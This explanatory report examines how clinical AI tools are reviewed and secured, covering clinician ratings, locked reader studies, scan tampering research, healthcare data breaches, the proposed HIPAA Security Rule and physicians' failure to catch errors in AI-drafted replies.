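Most reports have no rating. If 638 ratings cover 14.9% of the reports, there were about 4,280 reports, of which about 3,640 were unrated. The overall approval rate would have been 97% if clinicians had approved every unrated report and 12% if they had rejected them all. The true rate is presumably far from both extremes, but the ratings alone are not enough to determine it, because clinicians did not choose reports at random. Kadoury and colleagues note that clinicians review flagged and disputed cases more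 often than cases in which they agree with the model.

A rating also records an opinion, which is not always about correctness. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 were for a missed finding, 33 for a disagreement over a measurement, 24 for unclear or wordy text and 14 for slowness. The total covers all the registered models, including some that were still in silent mode. A positive rating may mean only that the result looked plausible. For example, the CathEF model uses X-ray video of the heart's arteries to estimate the percentage of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. If the model estimates 45% and the true figure is 38%, a cardiologist cannot tell for certain from the same video that the estimate is wrong.

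Researchers measured CathEF's accuracy by comparing it with an independent test, heart ultrasound, performed within seven days on 207 patients at two centres. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.84 at identifying patients with reduced pumping function and 0.90 at identifying those with a more severe reduction. It did worse when the blocked artery was the right coronary.

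DeepRV, a companion model for the right side of the heart, shows that users could approve of a model whose warnings are mostly wrong. When it reported normal function, it was right 95.8% of the time, but only 27.7% of its warnings were correct. If most patients have normal function, such a model could satisfy its users on most days. The ratings are still useful for monitoring. A fall in weekly approval below a set threshold triggers a re-examination of the model, and engineers can use the 19 complaints about the wrong image series or the wrong side of the body to decide what to investigate.

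### CHAIMELEON: hiding the prediction until the doctor has answered

The European project CHAIMELEON built a platform for measuring how an AI prediction changes a clinician's judgement. Galiana-Bordera, Aquerreta-Escribano and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the AI chasm in oncology*, describe how 46 clinicians, mostly radiologists, used it to review past cases of five types of cancer. Each clinician got 20 cases for each cancer type they worked on. The models predicted, among other things, whether a prostate tumour was high-risk and how long a patient with lung cancer would survive.

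Clinicians log in through Keycloak, an open-source program that manages identities and roles, combined with OAuth 2.0. The "clinical staff" role lets them carry out reviews, and they can open only anonymised cases relevant to their specialty. This is ordinary role-based access control, but the platform adds a condition that depends on what the clinician has already done.

1. The clinician reviews the images and clinical data without AI and records a prediction for every assigned case. When the last one is complete, the platform locks these answers.
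2. After 30 days, it unlocks a second review of the same cases with the AI prediction on display. The clinician answers again, and the screen shows whether she and the model agree.
3. Finally, it reveals the biopsy result or the patient's outcome, next to both of her earlier answers.

The lock at the end of the first step keeps the AI prediction hidden until the reviewer has recorded her own answer, so the prediction cannot influence it. The lock also stops her from changing that answer after she sees the prediction, which would make her look more independent than she was. Unlike most access controls, which keep information from unauthorised people, this one delays information that she is allowed to see. The 30-day gap also protects her judgement, by giving her time to forget individual cases.

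The AI-assisted reading always comes second, which weakens the experiment. Clinicians might do better the second time because they have practised on the platform, or because they remember a difficult case despite the gap between readings. Researchers could have separated these effects from the effect of the AI by having half the clinicians start with the AI-assisted reading. In the AI-assisted step, the platform also has a function that automatically adopts the model's suggested answer, which saves time but makes it easier to agree without thinking.

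The project's main published findings are survey answers. In 69% of responses, clinicians agreed that they go back to the patient's data when the model disagrees with them. Galiana-Bordera and colleagues later treat this as evidence that 69% of clinicians did check the data again, which is a stronger claim than a questionnaire can support. The platform could provide better evidence because it stores clinicians' answers from before and after they see the prediction for every case. Researchers could count how often clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and how often they did the reverse.

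A busy hospital could not wait 30 days between readings, but it could ask a radiologist to record a brief opinion before showing her the AI result. IHE recognised in 2022 that a result from software approved only as a "second reader" should not appear when the radiologist first opens the scan. It decided not to include that restriction in the result, so the display software has to get it from elsewhere. Asking for the radiologist's opinion first is also incompatible with triage. Dr Rao opened the woman's scan early because the flag had moved it to the top of her list, and she already knew what the software suspected when she opened it.

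### Real messages, hypothetical patients and a password

*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (2026) describes an environment that Gleason, Kidu and colleagues built at Johns Hopkins University to test language models on real patient portal messages. The models sorted 6,941 messages from 497 patients, flagged urgent ones and drafted replies. The environment ran inside the institution's firewall, had no connection to the live EHR, and admitted only the study team that the ethics board had approved.

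Before a message reached a model, software replaced names, dates, phone numbers and other identifiers with invented ones. The team tested this de-identification on 110 hand-checked items. The published rates imply that the software caught 78 of 82 real identifiers and wrongly masked 17 harmless items. Because it missed some identifiers, the team still treated every real message as PHI after de-identification.

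That decision was sensible, because a single missed surname can identify a patient even if the software has removed everything else. At the same miss rate, nearly 500 of 10,000 identifiers would remain in the text. More aggressive masking would leave fewer identifiers but also remove useful text. The software already removed some medication names by mistake, and a model cannot draft a good reply to a question about side effects without the drug's name.

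The software also limited what someone could learn by combining messages. Within a message, it always replaced a person's name with the same invented name, so the text still made sense. The invented names were not meant to carry over to other messages, because a reader could then have used them to link a patient's messages. The secure interface rebuilt conversations from internal data rather than from the invented names.

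*A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection* (Ez-zizi, Seelam and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype web application with much lighter security. It takes 20 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and memory test scores, and estimates whether a person has dementia or will develop it. It runs on a rented Amazon server behind a password and keeps no user data after the session. It has had no formal cybersecurity assessment, and the researchers say clinical use would require stricter access control, audit logging and version control.

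A password is reasonable protection for a demonstration with hypothetical patients, but much less so for real ones. The intended users may also enter historical patient profiles, and without an audit log nobody could later establish who entered which profile. The type of model adds another risk. It finds the 100 people in its training data who most resemble the new patient, so a working copy normally has to contain that data. The study used research records of 47,017 patients, so the server is worth protecting even if no clinician ever enters a real case.

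Development teams often leave security until the rest of the design works. *Integrating an AI platform into clinical IT* (Arshad, Ardalan and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform planned for a German university hospital after interviews with 35 computer scientists and eight physicians. The plan keeps data on site and deletes temporary copies after use, which limits the damage from a breach. But the team considered security and privacy only "implicitly", and left login and permissions for different user groups to later work. These are harder to add once the diagrams specify how every result moves from the model into the patient's record.

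### Open archives and altered scans

All these review procedures depend on outsiders being unable to reach the archive. In 2019 the German security company Greenbone Networks reported that hundreds of medical image archives around the world were open to anyone on the internet without a login, exposing the data of millions of patients. The archives' owners had connected systems designed for a hospital's internal network to the public internet.

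Systems on a DICOM network address each other by short names called application entity titles. Partly because DICOM is an old standard, many archives have relied on these names and the hospital's firewall to decide which connections to accept, although a name doesn't prove identity. IHE's specification for assessing AI results still uses the titles to separate ordinary searches from those that reveal rejected findings. For the web version of the same function, it requires the archive to accept requests only from designated network addresses. These measures prevent accidents, such as a surgeon opening a rejected measurement, but they don't identify the user, so a hospital also needs user logins and secure connections.

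Orthanc, the archive software that both PACS-AI and CHAIMELEON use, has had a related problem. In February 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned in an advisory, *Orthanc Server*, that versions before 1.5.8 did not turn on authentication by default when an administrator allowed remote access. An administrator could therefore unknowingly let other computers open the archive without a password. Updating the software or turning authentication on fixes the problem.

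The advisory does not show that either platform was exposed. CHAIMELEON puts Keycloak in front of its services, and PACS-AI requires hospitals to authenticate users on their own systems. But if the archive behind a platform's login page also accepts direct connections, a stranger could reach the scans without logging in, and the platform's audit log would not record the access.

Someone who can write to an archive may do more harm than someone who can only read it. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues used a neural network to add signs of lung cancer to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists who did not know about the alterations diagnosed cancer in nearly all the scans with added tumours and missed it in nearly all those with tumours removed. Even after the researchers warned them, the altered scans misled them more often than not. The altered scans also fooled an AI screening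 tool.

Expert review offers little protection against an altered image, because the expert and the model both examine the same one. If somebody had erased the blood from the woman's scan, the software would probably not have flagged anything and Dr Rao would have reported a normal brain. Her login, her permission to sign and the "verified" flag on her report would all have been genuine, and her agreement with the software would have looked like confirmation.

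Digital signatures on the images could expose such a change. The 2026 edition of the DICOM standard lets a structured report store the signature values of the images it refers to, so software can later detect any changes to them. If an image has no signature, the report can instead store a check value calculated from the image's contents. This protection is weaker because an intruder who could rewrite both the image and the report could also replace the check value.

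Both fields are optional, so a report without them is still valid. A signature check can also fail without tampering. According to DICOM, some compressed formats allow software to divide the image data differently when it passes a file on, which can invalidate a signature even though the picture is unchanged. The scanner needs to sign the images as it creates them for the signature to cover them all the way to Dr Rao's screen. An archive that signs them on arrival will give a valid signature to a scan that someone altered on the way.

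## 2018–2026: breaches and the dispute over multi-factor login

Digital signatures guard against a skilled intruder who alters a scan, but most of the breaches that hospitals report to patients begin more simply, such as with a stolen password or a spreadsheet uploaded to the wrong website. American regulators have proposed requiring multi-factor authentication, a login that needs at least two kinds of proof of identity. This requirement would have stopped some of the breaches below but not others, depending on which control failed.

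### Passwords that let strangers in

Vastaamo ran psychotherapy clinics across Finland and kept its therapists' notes in a central database, which an intruder copied in 2018. In October 2020 a blackmailer demanded about €450,000 from the company, began publishing patients' notes, and then emailed patients to demand about €200 from each. The breach affected about 33,000 people. Finland's data protection ombudsman concluded that the database had probably been open to the internet with no password on its administrator account, and the ombudsman's office fined the company €608,000. Vastaamo went bankrupt in 2021, and in 2024 a district court sentenced a man to more than six years in prison for the break-in and the blackmail.

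The fault was similar to the one in the image archives that strangers could open without a login. A firewall and any decent password would probably have kept this intruder out, so the case is weak evidence on whether a second factor is needed. The case also shows that the usual remedies for a breach suit health data poorly. Companies often offer credit monitoring, which is of little use to someone whose therapy notes are online.

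The February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare is the main case for multi-factor authentication. Change, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between American healthcare providers and insurers. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress that on 12 February criminals used stolen credentials to enter a portal that gave staff remote access to their desktops. The portal did not have multi-factor authentication. The intruders moved on to other systems, copied data, and on 21 February released ransomware, which encrypts files so that their owner cannot use them. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of about $22 million.

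UnitedHealth eventually put the number of people affected at about 192.7 million, more than half the US population. Change had disconnected its systems to contain the attack, so pharmacies could not process some prescriptions and practices went unpaid for weeks. The following January, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, proposed tighter rules. The proposal, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), refers to the attack without naming the company and cites surveys indicating that it affected an overwhelming majority of American healthcare providers.

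If the portal had required a second factor, the stolen password alone would not have let the criminals in. They might still have found another way, such as by tricking an employee into approving the login. Witty also told senators that UnitedHealth's policy already required multi-factor authentication on internet-facing systems. The company had not applied that policy to this portal, which it had acquired with Change in 2022.

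### Genuine logins, improper access

Multi-factor login does not stop people from misusing their own accounts. HHS cites a study in which insiders were the second most common cause of healthcare breaches in 2023, behind "miscellaneous errors" such as sending records to the wrong person. In one case that HHS settled, an employee of a large health system stole and sold the records of more than 12,000 patients. Investigators found signs that the organisation had failed to record and examine activity in its systems. In another case, security guards at a large provider allegedly used their own logins to read records they had no reason to open.

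Organisations can also obtain records by lying about why they want them. On 13 January 2026, the day it sued Health Gorilla, Epic warned the University of Michigan's health system, Michigan Medicine, about unusual requests from outside companies through a national exchange. Masson reports in *Michigan Medicine notifies patients of unauthorized access to patients’ medical information* that about 551 patients may have been affected. Michigan Medicine told patients that the improper access ran from 18 October 2023 to 12 November 2025 and that the records may have included diagnoses, medicines and test results.

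The access involved far fewer patients than the hacking cases but lasted more than two years, perhaps because a few requests at a time attract less attention than many at once.

### One supplier, many hospitals

A supplier that works for several hospitals holds data on all their patients, so one breach can affect people who have never heard of the company. Three such breaches became public in 2026.

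| Organisation | People affected | When intruders had access | How they got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xsolis | 1.4 million | 20 January 2026 | Phishing |
| Aesto Health | More than 9.5 million | 2–18 December 2025 | Undisclosed |
| NYC Health + Hospitals | At least 1.8 million confirmed; attackers claim over 12 million | 25 November 2025 to 11 February 2026 | Through an unnamed supplier, by an undisclosed method |

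Xsolis sells AI software that helps hospitals coordinate care and judge whether a patient's treatment meets an insurer's criteria for payment. On 20 January an intruder entered parts of its network after a targeted phishing attack. Awesome Capital's *1.4 million patients, 7 health systems caught in AI company data breach* (2026) lists the Mayo Clinic and UW Medicine among the affected customers. Fadilpašić's *US healthcare AI platform Xsolis confirms data breach* (2026) reports that the stolen data included Social Security numbers and insurance details.

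Xsolis, an AI company that received patient data from hospitals, described the stolen files as "limited" in number, but they covered 1.4 million people. A single file can hold a table with a row for every patient, so the number of files does not show the scale of the harm. Xsolis reported the attack on 5 June, 136 days after the intruder got in. Its model apparently played no part in the breach, which could have happened at any other office holding the data.

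Aesto Health helps healthcare organisations manage their data and move from one EHR to another, which requires whole records, often old ones, from many customers. Intruders had access to part of the company's Amazon cloud for 16 days and took the medical histories, insurance data and Social Security numbers of patients from more than two dozen clients. TechRadar's *More than 9.5 million patients affected by Aesto Health breach* called it the second-largest confirmed healthcare breach of the year up to September. People outside the company do not know how the intruders got in, so they cannot tell whether a second login factor would have stopped them.

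NYC Health + Hospitals, New York's public hospital system, noticed suspicious activity on 2 February 2026, but the intruders kept their access for another nine days. The system disclosed the breach on 24 March and blamed a supplier, which it did not name. In July a group called LeakNet claimed to hold 11 terabytes of data on more than 12 million people and published screenshots. SC Media's *Data extortion group claims 12 million patient records stolen* (2026) reported that the samples looked credible, but neither the hospitals nor any regulator had confirmed the number.

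LeakNet wanted money, so it had a reason to exaggerate, but the hospitals' figure is a minimum and could rise. Screenshots can show that someone has genuine records, but not how many, or whether the same patient appears in several tables. The confirmed data also includes biometric information, which may include fingerprints. If the intruders took usable fingerprint data, the people affected cannot change their fingerprints as they would a password, which is a drawback of using biometrics as a second factor.

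### What a hospital can ask of an AI supplier

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American industry coalition whose cybersecurity group has more than 480 members, published its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* in April 2026. According to the guide, hospitals often do not know which AI components they are using. An EHR vendor may build another company's language model into its product, and that model may run on a third company's servers and include open-source parts. A hospital that has checked only the EHR vendor knows little about the other suppliers.

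The guide asks hospitals to list all their AI tools, including AI features inside other products. It also offers sample contract terms on who owns the data, whether the supplier may train models on it, and how much notice the supplier must give of changes. Some suppliers refuse to sign the contract that HIPAA requires of outside companies handling PHI, or offer one-sided terms. Even with the guide's sample terms, a small clinic can do little about this except buy from another supplier.

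Before buying, a hospital should also place each tool at one of four levels of impact. Word prediction, for example, is low impact. Decision support is medium if clinicians make the final decision, AI-driven triage is high, and diagnosis without a doctor's review is critical. The software that flagged the woman's bleed counts as high, even though Dr Rao reads every scan, because it influences how soon she reads each one.

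These levels measure harm from a wrong or missing output and would be a poor measure of harm from a leak, so hospitals following the guide judge the sensitivity of the data separately. An administrative tool like the one Xsolis sells might do little damage if it stopped working for a day, but it holds enough data for a breach affecting 1.4 million people.

### Failures particular to AI tools

In August 2024 the security company Tenable reported flaws in Microsoft's Azure Health Bot, a cloud service that healthcare organisations use to build chatbots. Many customers share the service, so it must keep their data and systems separate. Tenable found that a feature for fetching information from outside systems could expose credentials for the service's own infrastructure, which could then be used to reach other customers' resources. Microsoft fixed the flaws, and neither company reported any sign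 that criminals had used them.

The weakness was in the software around the chatbot, not in the language model. Tools that fetch records for users need their own credentials, which may give access to far more than any one user could reach. A hospital could have given every employee a login token and still depended on Microsoft to keep the hospital's data separate from other customers' data.

A few weeks later, in September 2024, an AI notetaker joined an online meeting of doctors at an Ontario hospital. A physician who had left the hospital the year before was still on the recurring invitation, under a personal email address. The physician had since installed the notetaker, which found the meeting in the calendar and joined it automatically. It recorded the doctors discussing seven patients and emailed a summary to the people on the invitation, some of whom had also left the hospital. The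 hospital reported the incident to the province's privacy commissioner.

The hospital mistakenly treated a calendar invitation as only a scheduling matter, when it also gave access to patient information. Before notetakers, an outdated invitation did little harm unless a former colleague chose to join and went unnoticed. In this case, the notetaker recorded the meeting and sent out copies of the recording, although the physician did not attend and nobody had stolen a password.

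### Staff who bring their own AI

An employee at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore uploaded a spreadsheet of patient data to a public AI tool that the hospital had not approved. The hospital notified 3,182 patients and offered credit monitoring, according to Diaz (2026), *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*. The spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment between May and September 2026, and could include names, record numbers, departments and medicines. It held no Social Security numbers or financial account details, according to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026).

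The hospital found the upload during an internal review. It told the employee to delete the prompt, the conversation and the file, and asked the AI company to delete its copy. The hospital cannot inspect the company's servers, so it has to take the company's word that the copy was deleted.

Several similar cases came to light in 2026:

- On 25 May a file of orthopaedic patients' data went to an outside AI platform during a study at a Californian hospital system. The file may have included record numbers and dates of birth, Loma Linda University Health (2026) told patients. An ethics board had approved the study.
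- Between 10 and 20 June, staff at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York entered radiology patients' data into AI tools, against the institution's policy. The data had no names but did include record numbers and clinical details. Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, reports that the institution found out on 6 September, 78 days after the last upload.
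- An employee of a psychiatric facility in Washington State repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries containing names, diagnoses and medicines. The state wrote to the families of 12 patients, according to 葉 (2026), in *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料*. A similar incident at a state hospital affected four more.

No published account suggests that these employees meant harm. Two of the cases arose in research, where an ethics board may approve the use of patient data without anyone checking which website the researcher will use. Leaving out names protects patients less than staff may think, because anyone who can look up a record number can identify the patient.

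Surveys suggest that such cases are a small part of the total. 葉 cites figures from The HIPAA Journal showing that 40% of hospital staff had found colleagues using unauthorised AI tools and 20% admitted to using one themselves. These figures have the same weaknesses as the Nordic surveys on snooping. They also do not show how many people had entered patient data, which is what would make using the tools a privacy breach.

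Wolters Kluwer's *Health system size impacts AI privacy and security concerns* (2026) quotes an IBM finding that 97% of organisations with AI-related security incidents lacked proper access controls for AI. Judging whether such controls prevent incidents also requires the figure for organisations that had no incident. If that were 97% too, the controls would have made no visible difference. Wolters Kluwer commissioned its own survey on unauthorised tools and sells approved ones to hospitals.

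Hospitals can forbid staff from uploading protected health information (PHI) to AI services, block the uploads, or offer staff a better alternative. USA Health, a health system in Alabama, does all three to some extent. It bars staff from putting PHI into any AI service that has not signed a HIPAA contract, whatever the service promises about encryption or deletion. Its computers also block uploads that appear to contain PHI. The block will catch a spreadsheet that obviously contains PHI, but it covers only machines that the health system owns, and an employee can photograph a screen with her own phone.

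An approved tool that does the same job removes much of the temptation to use an unapproved one. It also brings the data under a contract and, if the hospital sets it up properly, into the audit log. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide gives limited help here because it leaves out AI that individual staff use only for their own productivity and refers hospitals to their acceptable use policies instead.

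### Altered and unavailable records

A leak leaves the hospital's own copy of a record correct, but if an intruder changes the record, a nurse with a genuine login may give a patient the wrong dose. In 2026, patient records were reportedly altered at MediMap, a New Zealand system that care homes and other providers use to manage medicines. The reports do not establish how the records were changed or whether anybody received the wrong medicine, so the case is weaker evidence than the others about which control to fix.

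Repairing altered records is slow. Restoring yesterday's backup would remove an intruder's changes, but also every dose that staff had properly recorded since. Someone has to use the audit log to separate the false entries from the genuine ones, and if the intruder used a nurse's account, the false entries appear under that nurse's name.

Attacks that make systems unavailable have a longer record in hospitals. HHS describes one that affected 5,000 computers at a trauma centre. Staff lost access to the EHR for 25 days, and also lost phone functions, surgical scheduling and access to digitised scans. In 2021 an attack on one company's cloud systems disrupted radiotherapy for cancer patients and exposed the data of more than 200,000 people. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally stopped Windows computers from working, and hospitals could not open records for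 varying periods.

### The proposal to rewrite the Security Rule

HHS published the proposed rule on 6 January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The proposal would end the distinction between "required" and "addressable" measures and make nearly all of them compulsory.

Multi-factor authentication would apply to all the systems that hold PHI or affect its security, and again whenever someone changes a user's privileges. HHS concedes that under the current rule, an organisation without a second factor "may argue that it is in compliance". The proposal would close that gap, with three kinds of exception:

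- **Old technology.** An organisation may keep using software that cannot support a second factor if it has a written plan to replace it and actually follows the plan.
- **Emergencies.** If the scanner that reads staff members' eyes breaks down, a hospital may let them log in with a username and a unique password until it works again.
- **Medical devices.** Older FDA-authorised devices are exempt if the hospital has installed the maker's updates. Newer ones are exempt for as long as the maker supports them, because the FDA already reviews their security.

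Under the last exception, triage software that the FDA has recently cleared would not need a second factor, but an ambient scribe that is not a medical device would. This is reasonable if the FDA's review was thorough and the hospital follows the maker's instructions. But the exemption depends on a product's legal category, even though a scribe may hold no more PHI than the triage tool.

Under most of these exceptions, the hospital's security official must approve other protections in place of the second factor and review them at least once a year. HHS notes that an official's signature does not make those protections effective, a problem that also arises with clinical sign-off.

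The proposal would also require organisations to divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest, and to monitor activity in real time, including the copying and transmitting of PHI. Each supplier would have to provide a written analysis of its safeguards by a qualified person and certify that the analysis is accurate. Hospitals would have to list in their technology inventory any AI software that handles PHI or that a developer trains on it. Every program would need its own identifier, so that logs could record an AI tool's actions separately from its user's.

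### The regulator's case

Breaches reported to HHS doubled between 2018 and 2023, and the number of people affected rose by 950%. Reports of hacking rose by 260% and of ransomware by 264%. In 2023, breaches involving at least 500 people affected over 160 million people in total. A few very large breaches can account for much of a rise in the number of people affected, so that number is a less steady measure than the number of breaches.

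HHS also argues that hospitals have treated the rule's flexibility as permission to do little. Its investigators repeatedly found organisations with weak technical protections or none, including one that had decided to encrypt its data but apparently did not. Encryption was expensive when regulators wrote the original rule in 2003, but most software now includes it, and HHS thinks most organisations should already have adopted it.

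The department puts the cost at about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. It does not predict how many breaches the rule would prevent. Instead it calculates that the rule would pay for itself if it cut the number of people affected by between 7% and 16%, or cut the cost per person by the same share, which is $35 to $82. Those figures imply that a breach costs about $500 for each person affected. Spread over five years, the rule would cost $6.8 billion a year, so it would have to spare

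$6,800,000,000 / $500 = 13.6 million people

each year. The Change Healthcare attack affected about 14 times that number. By this arithmetic, the rule would break even if it prevented one attack of that size every 14 years.

The real sum is less favourable, because the cost per person is probably lower in a giant breach than in a small one. Investigating a break-in is expensive whether it exposed 10,000 records or 100 million. The calculation also treats the proposal, which covers everything from new contracts to staff training, as one package. A second factor on remote logins alone might provide much of the benefit for a small part of the $9 billion.

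### Objections on cost and vague standards

Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that HHS received nearly 5,000 comments. According to the HIPAA Journal, the main objection is that hospitals would have to pay for compliance with money meant for patient care, and that small and rural providers already work on very thin margins. CHIME, an association of healthcare technology executives, warned of both the expense and the regulatory burden, according to Digital Health Insights' *HHS pushes sweeping HIPAA Security Rule update to 2027* (2026).

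HHS anticipates some of these objections in the proposal. It says that criminals also attack small providers, partly because they have spent less on security, and that the federal government offers some free security services. HHS also certified that the rule would not have a significant economic effect on a substantial number of small organisations. That judgement is about the sector as a whole and will not reassure a rural clinic whose software cannot support a second factor. HHS also maintains that the proposal mostly spells out existing duties. If so, its $9 billion estimate is incomplete, because it excludes what organisations would spend on finally meeting those duties.

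EHR vendors object that parts of the proposal are too vague to follow. For example, passwords would have to match the current recommendations of unnamed "authoritative sources". The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) argues that organisations would have to guess what compliance means and that enforcement would be uneven. The association accepts that HHS wanted a rule that would not go out of date, but points out that the department's breach notification guidance has long named specific NIST publications without causing that problem.

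This objection is easier to meet than the one about cost, since HHS could name a source and update it separately from the rule. The association prefers a set of healthcare security practices that HHS develops with industry under a 2015 law. By its own account, the programme behind those practices has published nothing new since 2024 and last updated its main documents in 2023. A rule that relied on the practices would go out of date unless HHS paid to revive the programme, which the association also asks for.

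HHS had planned a final rule for May 2026 but has moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the project from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The new date is a non-binding projection. Another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), thinks HHS will most likely issue a substantially revised rule, and that it is more likely to delay further or give up than to adopt the original text. Organisations would have 240 days after publication to comply, so even a rule published in July 2027 would not bind them until early 2028. By then, more records will already have gone to patients' apps under HHS's new privacy rule.

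### Which breaches would it have prevented?

Two of the organisations above and MediMap were outside the United States when they were breached. Their entries in the table are based on the assumption that a similar rule had applied in their countries.

| Breach | Most relevant measure in the proposal | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Vastaamo | Unique passwords, network controls | Very probably |
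| Change Healthcare | Multi-factor authentication, divided networks | Probably, if the company had complied |
| Xsolis | Multi-factor authentication, checks on suppliers | Depends on what the phishing obtained |
| Aesto Health, NYC Health + Hospitals | Checks on suppliers | Unknown, because the method is undisclosed |
| Azure Health Bot | Security testing by simulated attack | Possibly |
| Ontario notetaker | Ending access when staff leave | Only if the hospital had counted invitations as access |
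| Johns Hopkins upload | Real-time monitoring | It might have shortened the delay |
| Michigan Medicine | None that tests a requester's stated purpose | Probably not |
| MediMap | Protection against improper alteration | Unknown |

The Change Healthcare breach is the strongest case for the proposed federal requirement for multi-factor login, but UnitedHealth's own policy already required a second factor on the portal. A federal rule would have added the threat of a penalty and a yearly test of whether the control was working. The test matters more, because the company needed someone to notice that the second factor was missing.

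Xsolis has not published how the phishing message gave the intruder access, so it is unclear whether a second factor would have prevented the breach. A second factor could have made a stolen password useless, but if the message installed malware on the computer of someone who had already logged in, the intruder could have used that person's session anyway.

At Johns Hopkins, the employee was presumably entitled to open the data and could have passed any login check. The inventory would not have helped either, since a hospital cannot list a tool it does not know its staff are using. Real-time monitoring might have caught a spreadsheet of 3,182 patients as it was sent out, but hospital staff routinely make spreadsheets for legitimate reasons, so monitoring would produce too many false alerts, as the software that looks for snooping does. Blocking uploads to unapproved sites is a narrower task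 and would avoid most of these false alerts, but the proposal does not specifically require it.

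## 2023–2026: whether a signature shows that a draft was checked

A second login factor makes it harder for a stranger to sign a report as Dr Rao, but it has no effect on whether she checks a draft before signing it. Since 2023, researchers have studied this checking mainly in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and notes from ambient scribes.

### A draft that waits for a signature

These tools usually hold a draft until a clinician acts, except in a few programmes that let software prescribe without a physician's sign-off. When a patient sends a message through a hospital's portal, the software gives a language model the message and parts of the record, and the model's draft reply appears in the clinician's inbox. The clinician can start from the draft or from a blank reply, and the patient receives nothing until the clinician presses send. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*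 (Kuhn, 2026) explains that with an ambient scribe, the clinician edits the draft note, signs it into the EHR and is responsible for its contents.

This design complies with CMS's ban on signing unseen text, but approving an unedited draft takes a click or two and produces the same signature as approving it after ten minutes of checking.

Early users left most drafts unused. In a five-week pilot at Stanford in the summer of 2023, clinicians used on average 20% of the drafts available to them. Their replies took as long as before, although they reported less workload and exhaustion. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, including this pilot, and found low use in other live systems too. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75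 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. The software there drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had more text to look at.

A clinician who discards a bad draft has reviewed it successfully. The more dangerous drafts are wrong but look good enough to keep.

Research on automation bias gave reason to expect problems with expert sign-off on AI drafts. In 2023 the journal *Radiology* published an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

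| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Their qualifications and logins would have been equally valid whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

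### Twenty doctors and four wrong drafts

In April 2025, *npj Digital Medicine* published a similar test for text, by Joshua Biro and colleagues at MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. They could edit each draft before "sending" it to a fictitious patient. The researchers had included four drafts with errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

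- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct it adequately, according to epocrates. Seven to nine of the 20 (35% to 45%) sent the erroneous draft unchanged. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the errors on average and only one addressed all four.

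These counts also show that editing a draft is not the same as checking it. For each error, at least 13 physicians left it in place and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited the draft and still sent the error.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less watchful, an effect they call "vigilance decrement". If so, improving a model's accuracy could make its remaining errors harder to catch.

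The study is too small to give a reliable miss rate. With 13 failures among 20 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 85%. The physicians all worked in one hospital system, and the four errors may be easier or harder to spot than typical ones. The misspelled drug name tests proofreading, while the ketoacidosis case tests whether doctors make their own diagnosis before accepting the draft's.

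Nobody answered the same messages without a draft, so the experiment cannot separate the AI's influence from the mistakes that busy doctors make anyway. Some of the 15 physicians who missed the ketoacidosis might have missed it without a draft too. The setting could also have affected the result, because doctors may take less care over fictitious patients or more care when they know that researchers will study their answers. Errors were also unusually common, at four drafts in 18, which gave reviewers more reason to stay alert than if they met an error once a month.

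Even so, the simulation is good evidence that a qualified doctor can approve a dangerous reply when it is on her screen and she is free to change it. At least seven of the 20 physicians sent each erroneous draft unedited, which is too many to blame on one careless participant.

### If 20 drafts in 1,000 are wrong

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 drafts contain an error. That rate is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. If reviewers miss 65% to 75% of the errors, as in the simulation, the number that reach patients is between

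20 × 0.65 = 13 and 20 × 0.75 = 15.

The reviewers stop the other five to seven. All 1,000 replies carry a genuine signature.

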